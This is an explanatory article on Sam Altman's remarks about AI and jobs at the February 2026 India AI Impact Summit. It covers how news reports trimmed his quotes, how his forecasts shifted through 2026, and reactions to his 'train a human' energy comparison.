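# Sam Altman's Remarks on AI and Jobs at the India AI Impact Summit, and the Reactions to Them

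## What Altman said in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, told an international summit in New Delhi that artificial intelligence would disrupt the jobs people do now. He said it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways", but that people "always find new and better things to do". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that companies use to train and run most AI models, and Altman used the term to stand for the labour of AI. The speech and his other comments on the trip angered many people. The argument that followed was about whether people can compete with AI for paid work, whether new work has always replaced the work that machines took over, what has happened to jobs so far, and who bears the losses.

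Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the India AI Impact Summit, which opened on Monday 16 February and lasted five days. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, reported more than 250,000 registrations and at least 20 heads of state and government. The summit series began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where a small group of officials and executives mainly discussed the existential risks of the most advanced systems. The agenda was much wider by 2026. Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at Carnegie India who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo that it now included data on "economic transformation, jobs, impact on labor transitions". One of two voluntary commitments from the summit was to use data to assess AI's economic effects.

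OpenAI has a large business interest in India. Altman said in his speech that more than 100 million people there use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, over a third of them students, and that India is the fastest-growing market for Codex, the company's agent for writing software. Earlier that day, OpenAI had announced a partnership with the Tata Group, one of India's biggest conglomerates. According to Business Today's *'India will be one of the biggest markets for AI'* (2026), OpenAI will be the first customer of a new data-centre business at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's information-technology arm, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and perhaps growing to a gigawatt. Tata plans to give its staff the corporate version of ChatGPT, beginning with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees, and TCS intends to use Codex across its software teams.

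Altman was reassuring India about jobs while selling coding tools to one of its large employers of programmers. That gave him a commercial reason to sound hopeful, though it doesn't make his claims false. According to NDTV, the IT industry makes up about 8 per cent of India's GDP, and 500 million Indians are under 30.

### The speech around the jobs passage

Altman gave his keynote in a session that Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) lists for 12:45 to 13:00 on the Thursday. Digital Watch published a full transcript, and a second, time-coded transcript accompanies a video of just under eight minutes on Dailymotion. The two agree almost word for word on jobs. Where they differ, Dailymotion's is more reliable because Digital Watch's is garbled in places. For example, Dailymotion's has "No AI lab, no AI system, can deliver a good future on their own", where Digital Watch's has two muddled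 sentences about a world without worries over safety. A little later, Digital Watch's also contains an unexplained reference to a "superhuman problem".

After about a minute on recent progress and on India's use of AI, Altman turned to a forecast about AI itself. OpenAI believed, he said, that it might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". By superintelligence he meant AI that would outdo the best human executives and scientists at their own jobs; he included himself among the executives. If OpenAI was right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. Altman called this "an extraordinary statement" and added that "of course we could be wrong". He offered no unit for intellectual capacity, and without one it is hard to see how anybody could check the 2028 claim. A count of the operations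 that chips perform and a count of the problems that people and machines solve might give quite different dates. (His position on how far such systems should go has since shifted in emphasis: webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), from 1 December, reports his proposal for evolving limits on how much smarter than humans they may become.)

Altman then set out three beliefs that guide OpenAI. One was that wide access to AI is the only fair and safe path, and that control by a single company or country "could lead to ruin". He expected to need superintelligence to help design new ways of governing, partly to prevent "extremely unbalanced compute" (compute is the computing capacity AI needs). Another belief was that safety depends on how prepared whole societies are, as well as on the technical design of AI systems. The third was that AI will not develop exactly as anyone predicts, so many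 people should have a stake in shaping it.

Under that last heading he listed problems that he and his colleagues do not yet know how to think about. A superintelligence might serve dictators. Countries might use AI to fight new kinds of war. It was also unclear "when and whether" countries would have to consider "new forms of social contracts", meaning what citizens, employers and the state owe one another. Altman asked for a public debate about these problems "before we're all surprised". Most adults depend chiefly on work for their income and, in many countries, for a pension or medical cover, so the question of a new social contract is also a question about jobs. Altman left it open and began the passage on jobs about half a minute later.

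### The jobs passage

The passage starts 4 minutes and 44 seconds into the Dailymotion video and lasts about a minute and a half. Altman begins with the condition "If we are right, and systems continue to improve at this pace". Everything after that, including the disruption, depends on the forecast of rapid progress.

Altman first said that many things would get much cheaper and economies would grow much faster. AI was already improving access to good healthcare and education, he said, and in the coming years robots would make physical goods cheaper as supply chains became automatic. He suggested that perhaps only government decisions would limit this fall in costs. "The other side of this coin", he said, was that today's jobs would "get disrupted", because AI can do more and more of what drives the economy. In this account, goods get cheaper largely because machines do work that people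 used to be paid to do, so the low prices and the disrupted jobs have the same cause.

"Disrupted" covers both displacement, in which machines take over tasks or jobs that people did, and changes to jobs that survive. Altman did not say in the keynote how much of each he expected.

Altman then said, in a line that was widely repeated, "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways." Few people repeated his next sentence, "It'll be easy in some other ways." His example was that people seem "hardwired to care about other people much more than we care about machines". On this view, a chip may beat a person on speed, cost or quality of output, but the person may still win customers who want a human to have done the work. Altman gave a specific example the next day in an interview with The Indian Express, a national newspaper. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered*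 (2026), he named fine art as the least vulnerable profession. He reasoned that the price of human-made art has risen since AI image generators arrived, because buyers care who made it. He did not say on either occasion how much of the economy resembles fine art in this respect.

In both transcripts, an odd line follows the remark about caring for people: "We're somewhat less concerned about the long-term future." "We" more likely means OpenAI, as it does in most of the speech, than people in general. The preference for people over machines would then be Altman's reason for worrying less about jobs in the long run. If he meant people in general, the line might mean that they are hardwired to care about one another and to neglect the distant future. The words might also be a mishearing that both transcripts share. Shortly after the passage on jobs, both have Altman calling it a moral imperative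 that "our great-great-grandchildren can stay the same". He almost certainly said "say the same", because he had just said that people today can do things their great-great-grandparents could not have dreamed of.

"Technology always disrupts jobs," he continued. "We always find new and better things to do." The second sentence refers to things to do rather than jobs, and a person can have plenty to do without earning a wage. In the passage, Altman did not mention pay, how long it takes people to find new work, or whether those who lose the old work are the ones who get the new.

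To support the point, Altman said that people 500 years ago would have thought many of today's jobs silly, "like ways to entertain ourselves, create stress". He hoped that people 500 years from now would look to us "like impossibly rich people playing games", trying to pass the time. He stumbled over this sentence and restarted it, so readers of the transcripts might think the future people are judging us. The sense is that we would be judging them, just as our ancestors would have judged us. On this view, each age finds the work of a richer age frivolous, but it is still work. He added that we should all hope those future people feel "much more fulfilled than we do today".

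He ended by predicting that people would keep wanting to be useful to each other, to be creative, to gain status and to compete, though "the specifics of what we do day to day will probably look very different". This is a firmer claim than the one about games, since these wants have lasted through many changes in technology. But it is about what people will want to do, not whether anyone will pay them to do it.

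After discussing jobs, Altman returned to the subject of power. He said that "tools and wealth" were not enough for a democratic future and that people also needed agency. He said regulation and safeguards were "urgently" needed, and suggested that the world may need something like the IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear programmes, to coordinate on AI. He made no specific proposals for workers.

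### What the news reports cut

Few people heard the speech, and most knew it only from a few quoted lines. The clearest omission appeared the same day in the business magazine Fortune. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, shortened Altman's sentence to "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU". This removed the qualification "in many ways", and the article also left out his sentence about the ways in which outworking a GPU will be easy. These cuts turned a contrast between kinds of work into a flat statement that people will lose to machines. Angelo also wrote that Altman was "doubling down" on a prediction by the head of Anthropic, a rival company, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. The keynote contains no such figure and does not mention entry-level jobs.

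Angelo's story ended with Altman's optimistic lines, but it joined "We always find new and better things to do" directly to "I'm confident we will keep being driven to be useful to each other". Altman spoke for about 24 seconds between the two, mentioning the people of 500 years ago, the rich people playing games and the hope of greater fulfilment. Leaving out those remarks makes his optimism read as smooth reassurance, when in full it was stranger and more tentative.

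Other outlets shortened Altman's remarks differently. The Core, an Indian business site, kept "in many ways" but left out what he said next. The Tribune, an Indian daily, quoted the two sentences on technology and new things to do, then reported him saying that AI would "create new forms of work", which is more definite than anything in the transcripts. It also reported that he claimed "nearly" 100 million ChatGPT users, while both transcripts have "more than". Even Digital Watch shortened the GPU line in the summary above its own transcript. Its longer session report says humanity created "new, more fulfilling roles" after past upheavals, but Altman mentioned fulfilment only as a hope for the distant future.

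Even in full, the remark is not harmless, and bad editing does not explain the outrage. The rest of the remark is one short sentence and one example, and neither withdraws the claim about "many ways". When Altman used the phrase again, he kept only the gloomy half. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that he told an infrastructure conference in Washington on 11 March that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU". He did not add that it is easy in other ways. The later remark also makes the phrase's meaning clearer. Somebody owns the GPU, and if it does the job better than the worker does, the worker has less to bargain with.

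### His other remarks on jobs during the trip

On the day of the keynote, Altman also took a few questions from a reporter, and the Indian news agency ANI distributed the exchange. The transcript of the clip on Dailymotion covers less than half a minute. Altman did not catch the reporter's first question, which asked for his stand on "job versus AI", so the reporter explained that AI might cause job losses. Altman replied that AI would "definitely impact the job market", but that people had always found new things to do, and that he had "no doubt we will find lots of better ones this time".

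The video record of that clip, Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026), opens with a summary in which the spread of AI "will have an adverse impact on the country's job market". Altman had said "impact", without "adverse", and had said nothing specific to India's job market. "Job losses" was the reporter's expression. The editing made him sound gloomier than he was. However, his "no doubt" expressed very strong confidence, which is hard to reconcile with his keynote, where he told the audience to be humble because "sometimes our best guesses are wrong".

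Altman was more guarded with CNBC-TV18, an Indian business news channel, in an interview that The American Bazaar also dates to Thursday 19 February. Asked about layoffs, he said that there was some "AI washing" (blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway), but that he did not know the exact percentage. He said there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". Capacity, a trade publication on data centres and telecoms, also quotes him as expecting "more of the latter over time", meaning more real displacement, a remark missing from several other reports. He again promised new kinds of jobs, "as we do with every tech revolution". But *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he expected the real effect of AI doing jobs to "begin to be palpable" in the next few years.

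This was the closest he came on the trip to a dated forecast about employment. In acknowledging AI washing, he conceded that some of the job losses people attributed to his industry had other causes. He also said the real effect was still to come, which implied that the statistics would not yet show much of it in February 2026.

Altman discussed jobs at greatest length at the Express Adda, an hour-long public interview with Anant Goenka of The Indian Express, which Stellar Moments dates to 20 February. According to NDTV, he said, "I think there will be a lot of jobs". He said that every technological revolution had brought a panic about jobs, and that every one had "found new jobs on the other side". *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in the same interview he compared AI's energy use with the energy it takes to "train a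 human".

Reports of Altman's main historical example differ in a way that changes his argument. In NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, he says that people "panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution, and they were shockingly wrong", meaning that the fear of unemployment was mistaken. In Stellar Moments' version, which has gaps, people were "shockingly wrong about what the new jobs would be", a much weaker claim that nobody foresaw which occupations would come. Both accounts add that nobody at the time imagined being the head of an AI company or a YouTube influencer. That example fits the weaker claim better, since it shows how badly people predict new occupations but doesn't show whether the displaced weavers found work. Stellar Moments' page is a summary by an unnamed writer, so its wording is weak evidence of what he said, but it is reason enough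 not to rely heavily on the stronger version.

Altman told the Express audience that it was "useless to pretend there won't be a big change". He said the change would come more slowly than some people in the AI industry predict, "because societies always have more inertia", but that "eventually the change will be huge". In the same hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said that AI development would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and that this was "stressful and anxiety-inducing". These remarks are consistent if AI is improving quickly inside the laboratories but firms, schools and governments are slow to adopt it. In that case, judging AI's capabilities by its effect on employment so far would underestimate them.

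Asked which profession was most under threat, Altman told Goenka's audience that it was software engineering, the field he had trained in. He said the way he had learned to write programs was "now effectively completely irrelevant". He expected people at India's IT-services companies to "operate at a higher level of abstraction", as they had after every earlier advance in programming, and the amount of code to grow a great deal. In practice this means that a programmer describes what the software should do and the machine writes the code. Whether a company then needs as many programmers depends on how much more software its customers want, which Altman did not estimate. He advised young people to become fluent with AI tools, to be resilient and adaptable, and to learn what other people want and how to be useful to them.

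Also on 20 February, Altman spoke to students at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. According to The Federal's *Sam Altman*, he told them that some roles would disappear but "history shows new ones tend to emerge", often faster than expected.

### Four different claims

Altman's remarks in New Delhi contain a forecast of what AI will be able to do, a forecast of how this will affect jobs, a generalisation about history, and a hope. These require different evidence, and people who defend or attack his remarks are often talking about different parts of them.

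Altman predicted that early superintelligence may be a couple of years away, arriving around the end of 2028, but said he might be wrong. If he is right that societies change slowly, the prediction could come true without much effect on employment for some time.

Altman was vaguer about disruption. He said current jobs "are going to get disrupted" and that the effect would be palpable within a few years, but he gave no figure for the jobs at risk in any of the remarks reported from the trip. NDTV recalled that in September 2025 he had spoken of AI replacing 40 per cent of jobs. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that AI had eliminated far fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, and Eastern Mirror quotes him as "delighted to be wrong about this".

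Altman's claim that people always find new and better things to do is about the past, and historians and economists can test it against the record. The record alone cannot show that the pattern will hold "this time", as he told the ANI reporter it would. His appeal to history is also in tension with a forecast he had made a few minutes earlier in the keynote, that a superintelligence would run a large company and do research better than the best scientists. None of the machines in the history he appealed to could do either, so the more accurate his forecast is, the less the earlier cases resemble this one.

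Altman used the word "hope" or "hopefully" each time he described people 500 years from now as rich, busy with what look to us like games, and more fulfilled than we are. No evidence available now could confirm or refute that picture, and it leaves out the years in between. He was franker about those years in Washington three weeks later, when he said of the changing balance between labour and capital, "I don't think anyone knows what to do."

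## Altman's case that better work will follow

Altman has repeated his reasons for optimism about work in talks, interviews and an essay since at least 2023, though he has never set them out as a formal argument. Together they make a more careful case than the lines people remember from New Delhi.

### The argument in its strongest form

1. Human wants have no fixed limit. Once people have enough of one thing, they start to want another.
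2. People want to be useful to each other, to create, to compete and to gain status, whatever tools they have.
3. People care about other people far more than about machines, so they value some things because a person made or did them.
4. AI will make many goods and services much cheaper, which will leave people with money and time for new pursuits.
5. In earlier technological revolutions people feared permanent joblessness, and the fear proved wrong.

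Altman concludes that people will find new work after AI takes over much of the old, and that the new work will be better.

Altman's claims about wants, drives and the preference for people are about human nature, which he treats as fixed. In an October 2025 interview about whether today's jobs are "real work", covered in Futurism's *Altman Reality*, he said he was "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are". His claim about cheaper goods is a prediction, as is his conclusion that better work will follow. His claim about past fears is a generalisation from history.

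Altman's case depends most on the preference for people. Unlimited wants guarantee only that there will always be more to produce, and if AI can produce the new things more cheaply, nobody needs to hire a person to do it. But suppose AI cuts a family's bills for legal and medical advice, and the family spends the savings on singing lessons from a person, because it wants a human teacher. A machine can't meet that demand by being better or cheaper. The preference explains why the family would pay for such work, which the drives would lead people to keep offering.

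However, if the family's wages fall by more than its bills do, it won't have savings to pay the teacher. The argument therefore also depends on who receives the gains from AI. Altman proposed a way to share them in 2021 but did not include one in the New Delhi keynote.

He has also given few examples of the better work. In one, he imagines a graduate of the mid-2030s in a "super well-paid" job in space (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman says in 10 years' time college graduates will ...*).

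### What he told an Indian audience in 2023

Altman made an earlier version of the case at a talk in India on 7 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the interviewer, Satyan Gajwani of the media company Times Internet, asked whether Indians should worry, since so many of them do "somewhat rote work". Altman replied that "some jobs will go away" but that "there will be new, better jobs", which were hard to imagine in advance.

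In New Delhi, Altman hardly used two of his reasons for expecting better work to follow. One was that AI could do tasks but not whole jobs. A programmer using AI would in effect manage a team of very junior developers, each able to do a one-minute task, and would still decide what to build and how the pieces fit together. Altman allowed that AI might eventually learn to make those decisions too.

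The other was unmet demand. If every programmer became three times as efficient, he said, three times as much software would still be "not nearly enough". The number of programmers companies need is the amount of software customers want divided by the amount each programmer produces. If output per programmer triples, employment grows by two thirds when demand rises fivefold, but falls by a third when demand only doubles. Altman was betting that employment would grow, which makes sense while each piece of software still takes some of a programmer's time. Once AI can do the whole job, extra demand need not create any work for people.

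By Altman's account, that point is now much closer. IANS's *AI cuts three months of work to 17 minutes* (2026) reported him saying in September 2026 that Codex could probably do in 17 minutes what a start-up once did in three months. He sells Codex, so he may be exaggerating. Even so, his examples of what AI could do had grown from one-minute tasks to three months of work in a little over three years, and the distinction between tasks and jobs can no longer support much of the argument.

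In 2023 he also said that people could "adapt to any amount of labor market change" over two generations, but that if AI brought the change faster, the "socioeconomic contract" would have to change too. According to HCAMag's *AI not causing 'jobs apocalypse', says OpenAI CEO*, he had also predicted that AI could speed up the usual turnover of jobs, which he put at about half of them every 75 years. He did not repeat the caveat about speed in the keynote, although he forecast early superintelligence within a couple of years. His remark the next day about the inertia of societies partly addresses this concern, because if companies adopt AI slowly enough, workers may still have the time to adapt that his 2023 argument allowed.

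### The subsistence farmer

By January 2025, Altman had already said something close to his New Delhi line, remarking on a podcast with the psychologist Adam Grant that "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). Much of the keynote's passage on jobs reworks two paragraphs from *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the approach of superintelligence that he published on his blog in June 2025.

| | Essay, June 2025 | Keynote, February 2026 |
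|---|---|---|
| Observer from the past | A subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago | People of 500 years ago |
| How our jobs look to them | "Fake jobs", games we play because we have plenty | "Silly", ways to entertain ourselves and create stress |
| People of the future | Have "very fake jobs" that they find important and satisfying | "Impossibly rich people playing games", who he hopes are more fulfilled |
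| Lesson of history | "If history is any guide", we will find new things to do and to want | We "always" find new and better things to do |
| Losses | "Whole classes of jobs going away" | Current jobs "get disrupted" |

The farmer judges work by whether it produces food, and by that measure an accountant or a web designer is only playing. But accountants take their work seriously, and other people pay them for it. Altman infers that the jobs of a much richer age may not seem serious to us but could still be meaningful to the people who hold them. This is a good reply to the claim that no meaningful work could be left, but it doesn't show whether there will be enough of it or what it will pay.

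In the essay, the people of the future clearly have jobs, and Altman had "no doubt" that they would find those jobs satisfying. In the keynote he only hoped they would be fulfilled, and he spoke of games and passing the time without mentioning jobs. The essay suggests he meant work that only looks like play from outside, though someone who heard only the keynote could reasonably think he was predicting a life of leisure.

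He was more certain about history in New Delhi, though. He said "always" where he had written "if" in the essay, and he used the milder "disrupted" in place of the essay's frank phrase about whole classes of jobs. In the essay, he had also said that a fast-growing economy would let governments consider policies they could never afford before, and that many gradual changes would add up to a new social contract. In New Delhi, he listed the social contract among the things OpenAI did not know how to think about.

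Dailymotion's transcript of the keynote includes the odd line "We're somewhat less concerned about the long-term future". The essay also makes it more likely that this line was about jobs, because in it Altman calls people's care for each other a "long-term" advantage over AI.

### Washington, three weeks later

On 11 March 2026 Altman spoke at an infrastructure conference held by the investment company BlackRock in Washington. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, shows that he reused the GPU phrase after describing a possible future in which life keeps improving while GDP, "in the way we currently measure it", keeps falling because prices do. If AI does for ten dollars what used to cost a thousand, people get the same service but spend far less on it. His point applies best to GDP in money terms, since statisticians also publish figures that correct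 for price changes. He had presented cheaper goods as good news in New Delhi, but in Washington he said, "I don't know what it means to live in a forever deflationary world."

His interviewer asked whether people were thinking about such problems in the right way. Altman said of all of them that nobody knows what to do. He then cited the balance of power between labour and capital, and the GPU, as one example from a list of about ten things changing at once.

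"I'm not a long-term jobs doomer," he went on. "I think we will figure out new things to do." (Lichtenberg's news story dates the first sentence to December, but according to the transcript Altman said it at the summit.) But he said the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", with "very intense and uncomfortable debates".

Altman was not retracting what he had said in New Delhi, since his argument allows for people to find new things to do and still have less power to bargain over pay. But he did make it harder to defend the claim that the new work will be better, at least during the years of adjustment. Few people would say that a worker who moves from a well-paid office job to a poorly paid one has found better work.

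Other parts of the same interview support both his hope and the worry. That morning, OpenAI had announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions to train more people for the skilled trades. Altman described walking through a data-centre site where 10,000 people were working, and he expected the trades to offer "incredible jobs". AI is creating this new work now, though much of it lasts only as long as the building boom. He also spoke admiringly of founders he had met in India who wanted to build a "zero person startup", in which AI writes the software, answers the customers and handles the legal work. He expected OpenAI to sell intelligence on a meter, as utilities sell electricity or water. When a company buys metered AI instead of hiring a support team, money that would have gone to wages goes to OpenAI and its suppliers.

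### A calmer forecast in the spring and summer

OpenAI made some of the same arguments in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a study of 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs published in April. The study argues that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. Like Altman, it says that customers may want to deal with a person and that lower costs may raise demand enough for employment to grow. It adds that institutions may require a human to be accountable and that some work needs physical presence and judgement. Accountability may protect jobs where customers don't care who does the work, but only while laws and employers require it.

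Altman became calmer in May. He told a Sydney conference by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, gives part of the reason. Altman had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with a note identifying it as "Sam's AI", and then gone back to answering some himself. The experience persuaded him that many jobs have a "human part" that AI would not replace.

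This is thin evidence for the preference for people. Staff want to hear from Altman himself because he runs the company, but a customer with a billing problem may not mind who solves it. Altman had a stronger reason for changing his mind, since the losses he expected in entry-level office jobs had not arrived. OpenAI was also preparing to file for a stock-market listing, and calmer headlines about jobs could help it. He did not withdraw the warning altogether, and said that the risk "still may" become real.

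Altman went further in a written comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*. He wrote that he believed AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, and added, "This is not what I expected."

In July Altman gave up the idea that AI would bring much free time. He told the podcast "Relentless" that technology had long been expected to give people more leisure but had not done so at mass scale, and he did not expect AI to change that. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...*, was scathing about his further claim that people would complain of being busy but "secretly" be happy. The prediction fits the rest of Altman's case, because if wants have no limit, people will use their gains to get more things rather than to stop working. It fits less well with his keynote, in which rich game-players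 look for ways to pass the time.

### From better jobs to new businesses

In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that AI companies had spent years discussing extinction and disappearing jobs without explaining the benefits or how to limit the harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*. He mocked their message as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". He preferred to promise "more power and personal freedom", including "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses that we have ever seen".

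Altman had helped spread the message he was criticising. A year earlier, he had said that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the 'luckiest' kids in history*).

He explained the promised boom in September, in a conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He said that people with good ideas had often failed because they could not raise money, hire experts or manage a complicated supply chain, and that AI could now help with all of these. According to IANS, he gave the example of a man with a struggling laundromat who used ChatGPT to write marketing material, get advice on contracts and deal with suppliers. Altman hoped that more people would run independent businesses "instead of becoming small parts of large corporations".

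The laundromat is a fair example of AI helping a business without replacing anyone. Its owner probably could not have afforded a lawyer and a marketing agency, so he would otherwise have gone without that help. When a business could have afforded them, the same tools replace people it would have hired. A boom in new companies can therefore create few jobs, with the zero-person start-up as the extreme case.

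Altman promoted this opportunity while warning about the technology behind it. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* describes two interviews he gave to the news site Axios within four days. In one he said the next models would be "sobering for everybody", and in the other that there had never been a better time to start a company.

Altman's latest reported remarks on jobs come from an October interview at Stanford's business school, covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026). He said AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, though more slowly than many expect. He told the students to try something new, since people with "high potential, drive, ideas" and fresh skills often fare better than others in times of upheaval. That may be true, but it is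 a claim about unusually able people, while his New Delhi promise was about everyone. Fore notes that Americans filed a record 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, though an application may not lead to a business that supports its owner.

Altman's long-run conclusion barely changed from 2023 to 2026. In India in 2023 he expected people to "find a lot of new things to do", and he said nearly the same in the essay and in Washington. His reasons changed more, from the limits of AI and the demand for software to people's preference for each other and their chance to start businesses. His near-term forecasts went back and forth. In March he expected a painful few years, in May no jobs apocalypse, and in October an effect on "wide swaths" of jobs.

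Altman revised the near-term forecasts when mass layoffs didn't happen, which is to his credit. But the lack of layoffs could not test his long-run conclusion, which is about work that has yet to appear. He did give a date for one example, the well-paid job in space by the mid-2030s, but even if such jobs arrive on time, they won't show that there is enough better work for everybody. At the end of the BlackRock interview, the interviewer proposed meeting again in five years to see how things had gone, and Altman agreed.

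## Why the remarks made people angry

The best-documented anger from Altman's trip is about energy rather than jobs. Journalists quoted many furious replies to his comment on 20 February that it takes a lot of energy to "train a human", but hardly any to his remarks about jobs, such as "outwork a GPU" and "new and better things to do". There is little evidence that the GPU line caused a separate outcry, though reporters choose which posts to quote, and the jobs remarks may have angered people who weren't quoted.

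Some Indian coverage of his views on jobs was neutral. NE Herald quoted no critics when it reported that he had dismissed fears of mass job loss, and it added that Modi had called their meeting "very good". The closest thing to a direct reply was Hindustan Times' *Absurd Altman, Absent Aravind*, which mocked "AI bros" for promising that AI will create new jobs as it takes old ones. Its one example of a new job was the "slop cleaner", whom a company hires to fix the poor work of the AI that replaced its staff. The joke makes the fair point that new jobs are not necessarily better than the old ones.

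The coverage of Altman's trip includes no response to either of his remarks from an Indian union or politician. Nandita Haksar, who has written a book on automation and Suzuki's workers, reported in Scroll.in (2026) that unions held a nationwide strike four days before the summit opened, but over new labour codes. The unions said the codes undermined collective bargaining. In April the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES) asked for clearer notice periods, transparent severance policies and more retraining. HRKatha's *NITES calls for urgent reforms amid AI-driven job disruptions* (2026) presents this as a response to layoffs across the industry and does not mention Altman.

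### "Real work" and "a little useless"

Altman had already annoyed people with remarks about work. At OpenAI's DevDay in October 2025, the newsletter founder Rowan Cheung asked him how a farmer of 50 years ago might see today's jobs. Altman said the farmer would probably look at "what you do or I do" and decide it was "not real work", because farmers keep people alive and life had since become too easy. He also said he expected people to find "plenty of things to do".

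The headline of TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job?* attributes to Altman the claim that some disappearing roles were never real work. In the exchange the article quotes, Altman gives that judgement to an imagined farmer, who applies it to Altman's job too. The exchange resembles the thought experiment in Altman's June 2025 essay. Critics still accused him of dismissing the jobs most at risk, and it is easier for him to joke about his own job because he doesn't need the salary.

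Some people defended Altman by citing the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote about "bullshit jobs" that even the people doing them think are pointless. According to TechRadar, later studies gave this idea mixed support and often traced the feeling of futility to bad management rather than to the job itself. It is also an odd defence of Altman, because Graeber argued that workers see their own jobs as pointless, while Altman's essay predicts that people will find theirs satisfying. Workers also rely on the income from a job even if they think it is pointless.

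In early February 2026, about two weeks before the summit, Altman wrote on X that he had enjoyed building an app with Codex until he asked it for feature ideas and at least a couple were better than his own. "I felt a little useless, and it was sad," he wrote. In a follow-up he said he was sure people would find "much better and more interesting ways to spend our time", but that he was "feeling nostalgic for the present".

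This is almost the promise he made in New Delhi, and in this case the angry replies are on record. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘I felt a little useless, and it was sad’*, quotes an anonymous headhunter who asked Altman how he thought the average office worker would feel "when AI takes their job". Others accused him of crying "into a giant pile of money". A food writer said she had watched her career disappear as AI produced "hollow copies" of her work, using data taken without consent. Some users were angry not about jobs but about OpenAI's plan to retire older models they liked.

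Other programmers sympathised. Aditya Agarwal, a former chief technology officer of Dropbox, spent a weekend coding with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and felt wonder and "a profound sadness". He concluded that nobody would write code by hand again. Both men were describing the loss of a skill they were proud of, but neither faced the loss of wages that the headhunter was asking about.

### "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human"

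The loudest reaction followed the Express Adda on 20 February, where Anant Goenka put some common criticisms of AI to Altman. Altman first said the online claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water was "completely untrue, totally insane", because OpenAI no longer used evaporative cooling in its data centres. He accepted that electricity use was a fair concern, "not per query, but in total", and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power.

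Accounts differ on what Goenka asked next. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), he cited a claim that one query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges. According to The American Bazaar, he raised Bill Gates's argument that the efficiency of the human brain shows AI can become more efficient too. Goenka may have mentioned both. If he did bring up Gates, the comparison between people and machines was already part of the question.

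Altman replied that it was unfair to compare the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy a person needs to answer a single question. "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said. He said it took about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, and before that the evolution of the hundred billion people who had ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was between a trained model and a person answering the same question, and that on that measure AI had "probably" caught up. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some of the audience laughed.

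The accounting point is sound because a company trains a model once and then uses it many times, so it makes sense to compare the energy used for training separately from the energy used for answers. Altman gave no figures at the event, but in June 2025 he had said a ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A person who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 97 watts on average, or 0.34 watt-hours in roughly 13 seconds. Most people take longer than that to write a useful answer. By these numbers, Altman could be right about simple queries, although his figure is older than OpenAI's current models and harder queries use more energy.

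Altman's comparison is flawed because people eat whether or not anyone asks them a question. Giving the question to ChatGPT uses more electricity and saves no food. His point about evolution doesn't help either, because the model learned from text that people wrote, so all the energy used over human history counts toward the model's total too.

The Hindustan Times columnist compared the energy used to train a model with the energy in the food a person eats over 20 years. The food comes to about 17,000 kilowatt-hours, while training GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, took about 50 million by industry estimates. That is as much energy as the food for some 3,000 people. The columnist's conclusion that AI is less efficient doesn't follow, because a single model can serve many millions of users. The columnist makes a better point in noting that people keep their skills for decades, while GPT-4 was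 already out of date.

Most of the people who were angry objected to Altman comparing humans with AI, rather than to his calculations. Sridhar Vembu, the co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, was at the summit and wrote on X that he did not want a world "where we equate a piece of technology to a human being". He wanted technology to "quietly recede into the background". His job made it hard to dismiss this as hostility to technology, though his own forecasts about jobs were pessimistic. The researcher Matt Stoller accused Altman of "saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent". According to NDTV, one Reddit user called the remark among the most frightening they had heard from a "techbro", because Altman seemed not to understand that human life has value beyond a cost-benefit analysis.

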